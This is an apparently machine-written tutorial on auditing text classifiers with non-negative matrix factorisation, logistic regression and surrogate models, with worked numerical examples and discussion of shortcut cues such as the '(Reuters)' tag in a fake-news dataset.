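# Auditing text classifiers with non-negative matrix factorisation and other interpretable embeddings

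## Text classifiers, embeddings and what an audit asks

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or fake and genuine news. Developers fit it to texts that people have labelled, then score it on labelled texts they held back. A good score doesn't show what in the text the classifier responds to, and the purpose of an audit is to find out. One way to audit a classifier is to describe every text by a small number of dimensions, each tied to a group of related words. Analysts then train a simple classifier on those dimensions and examine them in order of the weight it gives them. They can obtain the word groups by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of word counts by the product of two smaller tables that have no negative entries.

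*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular fake-news collection of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake articles, on which simple word-based classifiers reach an F1 score of about 0.99. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged articles that really are fake, and recall, the share of fake articles that the classifier flags.) The genuine articles all came from the Reuters news agency, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. As a result, the tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A rule that looked only for this tag would classify more than 99% of the collection correctly without checking whether any of the stories were true.

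When Verma removed the agency's name and duplicate articles, F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. It was still 0.926 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights. The strongest words for genuine articles were typical of newswire writing ("said", weekday names, "factbox"), and those for fake articles were typical of web pages ("video", "featured image", "getty images"). Verma also tested the trained classifiers on LIAR, a separate set of short political statements with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They ranked false statements above true ones barely more often than chance, and none beat always answering "real". Verma concedes that some of this drop may come from the change from whole articles to single sentences. The deletion result, however, does not depend on a second collection. It matters for the choice of audit method because, when the evidence is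 a style spread over a thousand words, a reader who inspects words one at a time sees only small parts of it.

This kind of cue is a shortcut because it predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the task is about.

### Turning texts into numbers

The simplest numerical description of a text is a list of word counts, with one position for every word in the vocabulary. The list doesn't record word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same list. Most entries are zero. In Verma's data, where the vocabulary also included two-word phrases, the average article had about 190 non-zero entries out of 50,000. Each position can be named after the word or phrase it counts.

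Raw counts give too much room to words that occur everywhere. The usual correction, tf-idf (term frequency times inverse document frequency), lowers the value of common words and raises that of rare ones. In Verma's version, a word that occurs *n* times in a document, and in *df* of the *N* training documents, gets the value

(1 + ln *n*) × (ln[(1 + *N*) / (1 + *df*)] + 1),

after which the whole list is rescaled to length one. With 27,177 training documents, a word present in all of them has a second factor of 1, while a word present in 27 of them has a factor of about 7.9. The logarithm in the first factor keeps repetition in check: ten occurrences count 3.3 times as much as one.

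Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) is a different weighting, suited to tables that record how often words occur near other words. It compares the observed frequency of a pair with the frequency that chance would produce if the two words were independent:

PPMI(*w*, *c*) = max(0, log₂[P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) P(*c*))]).

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain the method in an appendix to *Speech and Language Processing*, *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, using counts from Wikipedia. In a small table of 11,716 co-occurrences, "cherry" appears in 486, "pie" in 512, and both together in 442. If the words were independent, they would co-occur about 21 times. The ratio of observed to expected co-occurrences is also close to 21, and its base-2 logarithm, the PMI, is 4.38. Negative values are set to zero because it takes an enormous corpus to establish that two rare words co-occur less often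 than chance. PMI is also biased towards rare words. "Strawberry" and "sugar" co-occur only 19 times in the same table, yet they score 5.51, more than "cherry" and "pie". Raising context counts to the power 0.75 before computing P(*c*) reduces this bias.

The same formula works for a word and a label. Verma's percentages give a value of about 1.07 for "(Reuters)" and the genuine class, which is practically the maximum when 48% of the articles are genuine.

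All these tables have thousands of columns. An embedding is any list of numbers that represents a word or a text, so a list of counts is one too, but a dense embedding is much shorter, typically a few hundred numbers, nearly all of them nonzero. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that dense embeddings allow fast comparison of texts but offer little interpretability. Word2vec, a standard method for producing them, shows why. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) describes a variant in which training adjusts the vectors so that the average vector of the surrounding words predicts the word in the middle. The prediction depends only on dot products between vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the rotated embedding predicts equally well, although each of its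 coordinates is now a mixture of the old ones. A coordinate may happen to line up with sport or religion, but nothing in the training objective makes it do so, and a large weight on dimension 17 therefore doesn't tell a reader what concept the classifier is using.

Classifiers with dense inputs can still be explained. Arras and colleagues compared a word-count classifier with a neural network that took word2vec vectors as input. The two had similar accuracy at sorting newsgroup posts by topic, and the neural network was more explainable by the researchers' own measure. They traced the network's output back to its input and added up the contributions of all the dimensions of each word's vector, so they interpreted whole words rather than individual dimensions.

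### Logistic regression

A linear classifier multiplies each input dimension by a fixed weight and adds the results. In the version for word counts that O'Connor (2024), in *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*, teaches, there is one weight for every combination of word and class, and the class with the highest total wins. With two classes a single set of weights is enough. Logistic regression, the most common classifier of this type in the work on interpretable embeddings, first computes a score

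*s* = *b* + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β*ₖxₖ*,

where the *x* values describe the text, the β values are the weights and *b* is a constant. It then converts the score into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Raising *xⱼ* by one unit while everything else stays fixed adds βⱼ to the score, which multiplies the odds of the class by e to the power βⱼ. The proviso is a real one for text, since words that belong together seldom vary one at a time.

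Training adjusts the weights to make the known labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights to prevent the classifier from fitting accidents of the training set. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks them all towards zero and tends to spread the weight across words that carry the same information. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero and leaves a shorter list to read. It may keep one of several words that carry the same information and drop the others, so a word's absence from the list is weak evidence that its cue played no part.

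### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An auditor who finds "(Reuters)" at the top of a list might make three claims about it. The first is that the word goes with the label in the data, which the auditor can settle by counting. The second is that a given classifier relies on the word, which requires examining the classifier itself. The third is that this reliance is a fault, which the auditor can judge only with a view of what the task is.

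*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) directly compares how strongly surface patterns are associated with a label in the training data and how much classifiers depend on those patterns. One of its tasks is natural language inference, which is deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava searched the training data for patterns associated with one of the labels and measured each association by an odds ratio, the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. To test whether two neural classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, depended on the patterns, they used a language model to rewrite sentence pairs so that the pattern disappeared but the relation between the sentences stayed the same, then measured how far the predicted probability of the label fell. The results for four of the patterns associated with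 contradiction are as follows.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 2.86 | yes | yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | 5.39 | yes | no |
| Absolute terms in both sentences, negative in only one | 8.05 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | 10.01 | no | no |

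In these four rows, the stronger the association, the fewer classifiers use it. The bottom row may have missed significance because the test had too few examples, since the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions. Removing it still lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 percentage points on average. The evidence for a difference between the two classifiers is stronger. Removing the patterns that only BERT used changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points in all three training runs, with confidence intervals that included zero. Both classifiers had the same training data, so counting patterns in that data could not have revealed the difference.

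A negative result from such a test also needs careful interpretation. On film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava tested eight lists of sentiment words, including "superb" and "excellent", and found that BERT relied on none of them, with an average shift of 0.67 points. They consider this correct, because words of praise are what the task measures and not a spurious cue. But their method requires each edit to preserve the label, so a positive review must still contain other praise when "superb" is gone, and BERT can use that praise to make the same prediction. A classifier that relied on praise words as a group could therefore produce the same result.

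Evidence that a classifier relies on a feature does not establish that the reliance is a fault. In the same study's toxicity data, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points. Removing terms for sexual orientation lowered it by 49.4 points, and removing religious keywords by 43.0. These figures are upper bounds, since the edits often removed several patterns together. An insult is fair evidence of toxicity on almost any definition, but a comment should not become suspect because its author mentions being Muslim or gay. Yet the automatic procedure listed all ten of its patterns, including insults, as spurious features. The size of the effect cannot distinguish fair evidence from spurious cues. The distinction also depends on the classifier's purpose, since "(Reuters)" would be a good cue for a classifier meant to tell agency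 copy from web copy.

### What the audit examines

The dimensions used in an audit can be part of the classifier or of something else. In the simplest case, the classifier is a linear model built directly on interpretable dimensions, so its weights explain exactly how it combines them into a score. The name a reader gives a dimension may still be inaccurate, and the weights don't explain any other classifier trained on the same texts.

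When a classifier is opaque, an auditor can train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates its outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a well-known method of this type. LIME deletes random words from one document, records the opaque classifier's output for each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The paper's test case was a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME attributed the classifier's predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, accuracy dropped to 57.3%. A version trained after manual removal of such words scored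 88.6% on the newsgroup posts and 69.0% on the web pages.

The header cue is in the data, so other classifiers can pick it up too. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) repeats the exercise with a random forest, a large set of decision trees, that is 92.4% accurate. For one post, LIME estimates that deleting "Posting" would lower the probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43. Each such explanation describes how the classifier behaves on texts similar to a single document. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a word can matter there but not across the classifier as a whole, or the reverse. Any surrogate is also less informative the less closely it imitates the classifier.

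Crowd workers without machine-learning training read LIME's word lists and judged which words to delete. The classifiers retrained without those words did better on web pages that the workers had never seen. Each sequence of three rounds removed 200 words on average, and at least half the workers had chosen 174 of them.

An auditor can also analyse a neural classifier's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute for a text. This comes closer to the mechanism than a surrogate does, but information can be present in a layer without affecting the output. An auditor can also easily mistake one network's activations for another's. Jiang and colleagues pass texts through a "reader" language model and describe them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few of its thousands of features. They state that they are interpreting data, and that the reader need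 not be the model that wrote the text. A logistic regression trained on those features is a linear classifier on interpretable dimensions, but its weights are not evidence about how another classifier works internally, even if both do the same task.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether word families work as an audit tool, and each can establish something different. Mathematical analysis can show whether the data determine a single set of factors and weights or several sets fit equally well, but it takes experiments with human raters to show whether people understand them. Benchmark scores show how much accuracy is lost by using readable dimensions. Tests with planted cues in word order, length or layout can expose what a word list leaves out, because the experimenter knows the right answer beforehand. Studies of trained networks can show which concepts the activations contain. The most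 direct evidence of what an opaque classifier relies on comes from changing a cue in the text or a dimension inside the model and measuring how far the prediction moves.

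## From word counts to ranked word families, step by step

An audit by word families starts with a table of word counts and ends with a short list for someone to read. Most of the steps in between are not new. In *Knowledge Extraction with Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for Text Classification* (2009), Silva and Ribeiro ran NMF on news articles and showed the top words of each resulting group, or factor, so that users could interpret it. They also passed the amount of each factor in a text, its loading, to a linear classifier. They did not sort the factors by the classifier's weights, a step that comes from ordinary practice with linear models.

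### Factorising the table

The table *X* has one row for each text and one column for each word in the vocabulary. Its entries are counts or tf-idf values. NMF approximates *X* by the product *HF*. Each row of *F* is a factor, with a strength for every word, and each row of *H* contains one text's loadings on the factors. Each text's row in *X* is therefore approximated by a sum of the factors, each scaled by that text's loading on it.

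Suppose the vocabulary has four words, "sorry", "unfortunately", "step" and "first", in that order, and the two factors are (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2). A text with loadings (3, 0) contains three times the first factor and none of the second, so its row in *HF* is (6, 3, 0, 0). A text with loadings (1, 1) has the row (2, 1, 1, 2).

In practice the auditor knows only *X* and has to find the other two tables. The usual criterion is the squared error:

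minimise Σᵢⱼ (*Xᵢⱼ* − (*HF*)ᵢⱼ)², with every entry of *H* and *F* at least zero.

The factors are readable because the factorisation allows no negative numbers. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, explains that each factor can be read as a bag of words, and that factors can only add words to a text. Because a few factors must rebuild many texts, each factor tends to collect words that occur together in several texts. Principal component analysis, an older way to compress a table, allows negative entries, so one component can add "court" to a text and another can remove it. The top words of a component are therefore a poor guide to what it contributes.

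Gillis points out that squared error implicitly assumes Gaussian noise, which is doubtful for word counts, where most entries are zero. For text, some analysts prefer the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢⱼ [*Xᵢⱼ* log(*Xᵢⱼ* / (*HF*)ᵢⱼ) − *Xᵢⱼ* + (*HF*)ᵢⱼ]. Like squared error, it equals zero only when *X* and *HF* match.

### The multiplicative updates

Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000), gave a simple method for finding the two tables. It starts from positive numbers, usually random ones, and alternates between two rules. For a table with texts in its rows, they are

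*Hᵢₐ* ← *Hᵢₐ* × (*XF*ᵀ)ᵢₐ / (*HFF*ᵀ)ᵢₐ

*Fₐⱼ* ← *Fₐⱼ* × (*H*ᵀ*X*)ₐⱼ / (*H*ᵀ*HF*)ₐⱼ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. In the first rule, the numerator multiplies the text's counts by the factor's word strengths and adds up the results. The denominator does the same with the text's current reconstruction in place of its real counts. If the text contains more of the factor's words than the reconstruction does, the ratio exceeds 1 and the loading grows.

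Suppose the factors in the four-word example are already correct and the text (6, 3, 0, 0) starts with a loading of 1 on the first factor. The numerator is 6 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 15. The reconstruction is (2, 1, 0, 0), so the denominator is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and the loading becomes 1 × 15/5 = 3. If the loading started at 5, the denominator would be 25 and the loading would fall to 5 × 15/25 = 3. One step is enough here only because the two factors share no words.

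The rules are a form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each number in the direction that lowers the error. For a loading, gradient descent has the form

*Hᵢₐ* ← *Hᵢₐ* + *ηᵢₐ* [(*XF*ᵀ)ᵢₐ − (*HFF*ᵀ)ᵢₐ],

where *η* is the step size. The subtraction can push a loading below zero. Lee and Seung chose the step size *ηᵢₐ* = *Hᵢₐ* / (*HFF*ᵀ)ᵢₐ. With that value the subtracted part equals *Hᵢₐ* and cancels the *Hᵢₐ* at the front, which leaves only the ratio. Numerator and denominator are both sums of products of non-negative numbers, so a positive entry can shrink towards zero but can't cross it.

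Since these steps are not small, it isn't obvious that they lower the error, but Lee and Seung proved that they never raise it. For one text, with *F* fixed, they construct a quadratic function of the loadings that equals the error at the current loadings and is never below it elsewhere. The update moves to the minimum of this function, where its value is no higher than the current error. Since the new error is no higher than that value, the update cannot raise the error. The same argument works for *F* with *H* fixed. *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Cho, 2025) is a supplementary guide to the proofs.

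A falling error does not guarantee the best factorisation. The problem is convex in either table alone but not in both together, and Gillis notes that it is NP-hard in general, so practical methods look for a solution that small changes cannot improve. Gillis argues that Lee and Seung's rules can fail to reach one, although Lee and Seung state that they always do. Once an entry equals zero, multiplication cannot make it positive, even where a positive value would reduce the error. One remedy is to keep every entry above a tiny positive number. The updates are also slow. In Gillis's comparison on a document table of 7,094 by 41,681, hierarchical alternating least squares found the best solutions in the time allowed. This method solves for one factor at a time and sets negative results to zero.

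Most auditors will use a library. The Python library scikit-learn uses a coordinate-descent solver by default and offers the multiplicative rules as an alternative. It stops after at most 200 iterations unless the user raises the limit, according to its documentation page, *NMF*. Scikit-learn calls the table of loadings *W* (*H* above) and the table of factors *H* (*F* above). If the starting values are random, an auditor should fix the random seed, or a second run may produce different factors.

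### Loadings for a new text

A classifier has to handle texts that were not in *X*. For each new text, the auditor keeps *F* fixed and finds the non-negative loadings *h* that minimise the squared difference between the text's counts *x* and the reconstruction *hF*. This non-negative least-squares problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local solution. In scikit-learn, `transform` solves it. The auditor must prepare the new text in the same way as the training texts, using the tf-idf values computed from them.

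A text that contains "unfortunately" twice, "step" once and neither of the other words has the counts (0, 2, 1, 0). Its best loadings are 0.4 and 0.2, and its reconstruction is (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The text loads on the "sorry" family although it never uses the word "sorry". Word families generalise in this way, but they can also fit a text poorly. The squared counts of this text add up to 5, and the squared error of the reconstruction is 4, so the factors leave 80% of the squared total unexplained. An auditor can compute this share for every text and treat high values as a warning that the loadings omit most of what the text contains.

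For the same reason, the auditor should compute the factors from the training texts alone. NMF doesn't use the labels, but factors also fitted to the test texts would describe those texts better than they would describe new ones.

### A second route through word vectors

The alternative starts from a table whose rows and columns are both words. Hillebrand, Biesner and colleagues (2020) describe one way to build it in *Interpretable Topic Extraction and Word Embedding Learning using row-stochastic DEDICOM*. They convert the text to lower case, split it into words, and delete stop words (very common words such as "the"), punctuation, digits and single characters. They then move a symmetrical window of size 7 along the text. Each neighbour *d* words from the central word adds 1/*d* to the count for that pair. They convert the counts to PPMI, which has no negative entries, so NMF can factorise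 the table. Their own method resembles NMF but also estimates how strongly the factors relate to one another, and they compare it with NMF.

If *S* is the PPMI table, the factorisation is *S* ≈ *AB*. Row *w* of *A* is the vector of word *w*, and the highest values in a column of *A* identify that dimension's word family. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, did this on a much larger scale, with the 40,000 most frequent word forms of an American English corpus and co-occurrence counts from a web collection. They discarded pairs of words and grammatical contexts that fell below a frequency cut-off of 20, because PMI exaggerates rare coincidences. To save computation they compressed the PPMI tables to 2,000 columns before the final step, in which they minimised

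Σᵢ (‖*Xᵢ* − *AᵢD*‖² + *λ*‖*Aᵢ*‖₁),

where *Xᵢ* is the compressed row for word *i*, *Aᵢ* is its new vector and *D* is a table that turns the new dimensions back into the old. The second term penalises the sum of the vector's entries and so pushes many of them to zero. Murphy and colleagues required *A* to be non-negative but let *D* have negative entries, which makes the method a variant of NMF and not NMF itself. The result is a vector with about 50 non-zero entries for the average word.

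To represent a whole text, the auditor averages the vectors of its words. If word *w* occurs *n_w* times in a text of *L* words, the text's value on dimension *a* is

*eₐ* = (1/*L*) Σ_w *n_w A_wa*.

For instance, if "sorry" has the vector (0.9, 0), "step" (0.1, 0.8) and "first" (0, 0.7), a text containing "sorry", "sorry", "step" and "first" has the average vector (0.475, 0.375). An average of non-negative vectors is also non-negative, and each dimension still corresponds to the same word family.

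Averaging also lets the auditor split the classifier's score into a contribution from each word. Substituting the average into a linear score gives *b* + (1/*L*) Σ_w *n_w u_w*, where *u_w* = Σₐ *βₐ A_wa*. Each word therefore has an effective weight *u_w*, and words with similar vectors have similar weights. In an audit of fake-news classifiers, Verma used one weight per word or short phrase so that deleting the top words would be a well-defined test, and accepted that this design could not generalise from one word to another. An averaged embedding gives the auditor weights for single words as well as for families. It also gives weights to words that never occur in the labelled texts, as long as they were in the corpus used to build the vectors.

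The two routes group words differently. A table of texts and words groups words that occur in the same texts, as "sorry" and "unfortunately" might. A table of words and contexts gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", even if they never appear in the same article. Vectors from general web text reflect general usage, so they may contain no family for a habit peculiar to the collection under audit, such as an agency's way of opening its reports. Factorising the dataset directly is therefore a safer way to find its shortcuts, but general vectors are more useful when the labelled collection is small.

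### Training the classifier and ranking the factors

Next, the auditor trains a logistic regression on the loadings or averages. Suppose it predicts whether a reply refuses a request, and training on the four-word factors produces weights of +1.5 for the first factor and −1.0 for the second, with a constant of zero. The calculation for four texts looks like this.

| Text | Counts of sorry, unfortunately, step, first | Loadings | Score | Probability of refusal |
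|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2 | −2.0 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 |

Text 4, for example, scores 1.5 × 1 − 1.0 × 1 = 0.5, and 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁵) is 0.622. Apology words raise the classifier's refusal score, and instruction words lower it.

The weights 1.5 and −1.0 are not yet comparable, because the effect of a weight also depends on how much its dimension varies. In scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a model predicts wages from survey data. Union membership has the largest raw weight, but it can only be 0 or 1, whereas age spans several decades. Multiplying each weight by its variable's standard deviation shows that age, experience and education have the most influence.

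For the refusal classifier, the loadings on the first factor are 3, 1, 0 and 1. Their mean is 1.25, their variance is 1.1875 and their standard deviation is about 1.09, so the standardised weight is 1.5 × 1.09 ≈ 1.63. The loadings on the second factor are 0, 0, 2 and 1. Their standard deviation is about 0.83, so the standardised weight is −1 × 0.83 = −0.83. (The variance here is the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of texts. Software that divides by one less gives weights of 1.89 and −0.96, and the same ranking.) The auditor keeps the signs but sorts by absolute value, so the apology factor comes first.

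For each factor near the top, the auditor then lists the words with the highest strengths in its row of *F*. The first factor's list is "sorry" (2) and "unfortunately" (1). Printing the strengths with the words helps distinguish a factor made up almost entirely of one word from a factor with fifty words of similar strength. Words that are frequent everywhere can rank high in several lists, so the auditor can divide each strength by the word's total over all factors to produce a second list of the words most specific to the factor.

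The final step is to read the texts with the highest loadings. A word list doesn't show the words in context, so a name for the factor based on the list alone could be wrong. "Step" and "first", for example, might come from recipes, legal procedures or mathematical solutions. The auditor should also read some texts with middling loadings, because the extreme ones may be odd cases, such as a page that repeats a single phrase. Texts that load highly on the factor but carry the opposite label are worth reading too. If the apology factor is high in replies that apologise for a delay and then help, the classifier probably makes mistakes on those replies.

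Ranking by standardised weight can miss rare cues. If a factor has a loading of 1 in 1% of texts and 0 in the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so even a weight of 5 becomes a standardised weight of only 0.5. But in the few texts that contain it, the factor multiplies the odds of the class by about 148. To catch such cases, the auditor can also list the largest single contributions, *βₐHᵢₐ*, and note which factors produce them.

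Standardised weights can also mislead when factors rise and fall together. scikit-learn's wage example refits the model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data to see how far each weight moves. The same check takes little time on a few hundred factors. If a factor's weight changes sign between subsets, an audit should not present it as a firm finding.

### Why the scale of a factor is arbitrary

Suppose we multiply the first factor by 10, so that it becomes (20, 10, 0, 0), and divide its loadings by 10, so that they become 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.1. The product *HF* and the error do not change. To give the same scores, the classifier now needs a weight of 15 on that factor. Text 1 still scores 15 × 0.3 = 4.5, text 2 scores 1.5, and text 4 scores 15 × 0.1 − 1.0 = 0.5. Every probability in the table stays the same, although the raw weight is ten times as large.

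A ranking by raw weight would therefore depend on the arbitrary scale of the factorisation. Gillis says that this freedom of scale is not an issue in practice, which is true of the approximation but not of the ranking. The standardised weight is still 1.63 (15 × 0.109), because the standard deviation of the loadings has fallen from 1.09 to 0.109.

The predictions stay the same only if the weight can grow to compensate. An L2 penalty is proportional to the square of each weight, so raising a weight from 1.5 to 15 makes its penalty a hundred times larger. Training would then shrink the rescaled factor's weight more strongly, and both the predictions and the ranking could change. The auditor can prevent this by dividing each factor's loadings by their standard deviation before training. The fitted weights are then already standardised, and the penalty no longer depends on the factors' original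 scales.

Another convention is to scale each row of *F* so that its strengths add up to 1. The first factor becomes (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0), and the loadings of the four texts become 9, 3, 0 and 3. On raw counts, each loading is the number of words in the text that the factor accounts for. The weight becomes 0.5, so each additional word from the family adds half a point to the score. This version is easier to explain, but the ranking still needs standardised weights.

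### Choices that change the result

Silva and Ribeiro's experiment shows how much depends on decisions made before anyone reads a factor. They used Reuters-21578, a standard collection of financial news, with 9,603 articles for training and 3,299 for testing. They removed stop words, reduced the remaining words to their stems and dropped every term found in fewer than 190 documents, which left 497 terms. They computed 200 factors and represented each by its five strongest words. The factors they printed included one on trade, one on grain, one on interest rates and money markets, and one on shipping. A support vector machine, another linear classifier in the version they used, reached an average F1 of 69.52% over ten categories with the 497 terms and 75.44% with the 200 factors.

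The gain is weak evidence that factors classify better than words in general. The baseline had only 497 terms, and more than half of the improvement comes from one category, ship, where F1 rose from 31.37% to 62.00%. Silva and Ribeiro also used the same penalty setting for both classifiers, although terms and loadings may have very different scales, so the penalty may have affected one classifier more than the other. The spread over their ten random starts is more useful to an auditor. The standard deviation was 10.03 points for ship and 6.37 for wheat, so an audit that runs NMF once could be describing an unusual run. Verma's classifiers, with a fixed seed, gave the same result each time, which mattered when the differences of interest were around 0.01. An auditor who uses NMF can fix the seed too, but should still repeat the procedure with other seeds and report which word families recur.

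A cue that is missing from the columns of *X* cannot appear in any factor, so the vocabulary limits what the audit can find. Silva and Ribeiro's threshold of 190 documents would remove a tag that appears in only 150 articles, even if all of them had the same label. Hillebrand and colleagues' preparation would remove dates, list numbers and brackets, any of which could be a shortcut. These steps suit a study of topics, but the first run of an audit should keep as much of the text as possible. The auditor can delete material later and see how the score changes.

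Stop words need particular care for the same reason. Function words reveal little about topic but a good deal about style, and a stop-word list that includes contractions may delete "can't" and "won't", which are among the plainest signs of a refusal. But if every stop word stays in, a squared-error fit to raw counts uses factors on words like "the", because they have the largest counts. Tf-idf reduces this problem without removing the words. Stemming merges "refuse", "refused" and "refusing" into one column, which shortens the word lists but hides any difference in how the classifier treats the forms.

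The number of factors determines how finely the method divides the vocabulary. Gillis calls the choice tricky and lists three ways to make it: trial and error, expert knowledge, and the rate at which the singular values of *X* decline (a measure of how much each further dimension would add). When Hillebrand and colleagues extracted six topics from a text that combined three Wikipedia articles, on soccer, bees and Johnny Depp, soccer split into one topic about play and another about the organisation of the professional game. Too few factors may merge a shortcut with a topic that happens to accompany it, while too many may spread it over several factors, none with a large weight. Word vectors for a general vocabulary need far more dimensions than a single collection does, and those of Murphy and colleagues performed well only with at least 1,000. Since no number is correct in itself, it makes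 sense to run the audit with, say, 20, 50, 100 and 200 factors and check whether the same families rank highest.

Normalisation determines whether the length of a text affects its loadings. Texts 1 and 2 in the refusal example contain "sorry" and "unfortunately" in the same proportion, but text 1 has three times as many of each, and its probability of refusal is 0.989 against 0.818. If the auditor rescales each row of *X* to unit length, as Verma's tf-idf does, both texts become (0.894, 0.447, 0, 0) and have a loading of 0.447. No classifier trained on those loadings could tell them apart. Raw counts therefore let text length affect the classifier through a loading labelled as a word family, and rescaling largely removes that effect. An auditor who suspects that length is a shortcut can rescale the rows and add length as a separate, named dimension.

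### Surrogates for an opaque classifier

So far the weights belong to a classifier that the auditor has trained. To examine someone else's opaque classifier, the auditor can factorise the texts in the same way but train the linear model on the opaque classifier's outputs instead of human labels. The linear model is then a surrogate, and its ranked factors show which word families go with the opaque classifier's decisions. If that classifier gives probabilities, fitting the surrogate to their log-odds, ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)], is better than fitting it to the final labels, which discard the difference between 0.51 and 0.99. The texts don't need human labels, so any suitable collection will do. An auditor with access to a network's activations could factorise those as well, but a surrogate needs only inputs and outputs.

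Before showing any word family, the auditor has to report how often the surrogate agrees with the opaque classifier on texts that weren't used to fit the surrogate. The ranking is an exact account of the surrogate, as implied by scikit-learn's warning that conclusions drawn from weights apply to the fitted model. But a surrogate that agrees poorly with the classifier still produces a neat list of weighted words, and the list doesn't show the poor agreement. Measuring agreement on the texts used for fitting is not enough, because a model with hundreds of factors can fit chance patterns in those texts.

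Overall agreement can make a surrogate look better than it is when one class is rare. Suppose that the opaque classifier marks 100 of 1,000 held-out replies as refusals, the surrogate marks 80, and 60 replies are marked by both. They disagree on 40 + 20 = 60 replies, so they agree on 94%. A rule that never predicts refusal would agree with the opaque classifier on 90%. The surrogate finds only 60% of the replies that the opaque classifier marks as refusals. A report should give all these figures and, if the surrogate was fitted to log-odds, the share of the log-odds variance that it reproduces on held-out texts.

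A surrogate may match human labels more accurately than the classifier it imitates and still explain that classifier badly, because it should reproduce the classifier's mistakes as well as its successes. The 60 replies on which the surrogate and the classifier disagree are also worth reading. If most of them are short or laid out as lists, the opaque classifier may be responding to length or layout, which the factors do not describe.

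A surrogate can agree closely with a classifier while relying on different features. If nearly all refusals in the collection are both short and apologetic, a surrogate based on apologies can match a classifier that uses only length. The two would disagree on long apologies and on short refusals without an apology, so the auditor should find or write such texts and measure agreement on them separately.

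## What the mathematics guarantees about factors and weights

Word families can fit the texts perfectly and still misrepresent the classifier, for two reasons. NMF may have several equally good solutions with different families, and a linear classifier may need a large weight on a dimension unrelated to the label. Both problems can occur with only two dimensions.

### Two sets of families behind the same predictions

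Suppose a vocabulary has two words, which appear *a* and *b* times in a text, and NMF returns the factors (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the text has loadings *h*₁ and *h*₂, then *a* = 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ and *b* = *h*₁ + 2*h*₂. A classifier that gives the first factor a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0 has the score *h*₁, which equals (2*a* − *b*)/3.

The factors (1, 0) and (0, 1) also describe these texts, with a single word in each family. The loadings are then the counts *a* and *b*, and weights of 2/3 and −1/3 give the same score as before, 2*a*/3 − *b*/3.

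| Counts of *a*, *b* | Loadings on (2, 1) and (1, 2) | Score with weights 1 and 0 | Score from single-word factors, weights 2/3 and −1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |

An auditor using the mixed factors would report that a family containing *a* and *b* raises the score, while one using the single-word factors would report that *b* lowers it. Both factorisations reproduce the counts exactly and both classifiers make the same predictions, so an auditor cannot use reconstruction error or accuracy to choose between the reports.

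The second report is the better guide to what happens when someone edits one of these texts. If the text with counts (3, 3) gains one more *b*, its score falls from 1 to 2/3. In the mixed description, the loadings move from (1, 1) to (2/3, 5/3). The loading on the first factor falls even though *b* is in that factor's list, because the second factor accounts for a surplus of *b* better.

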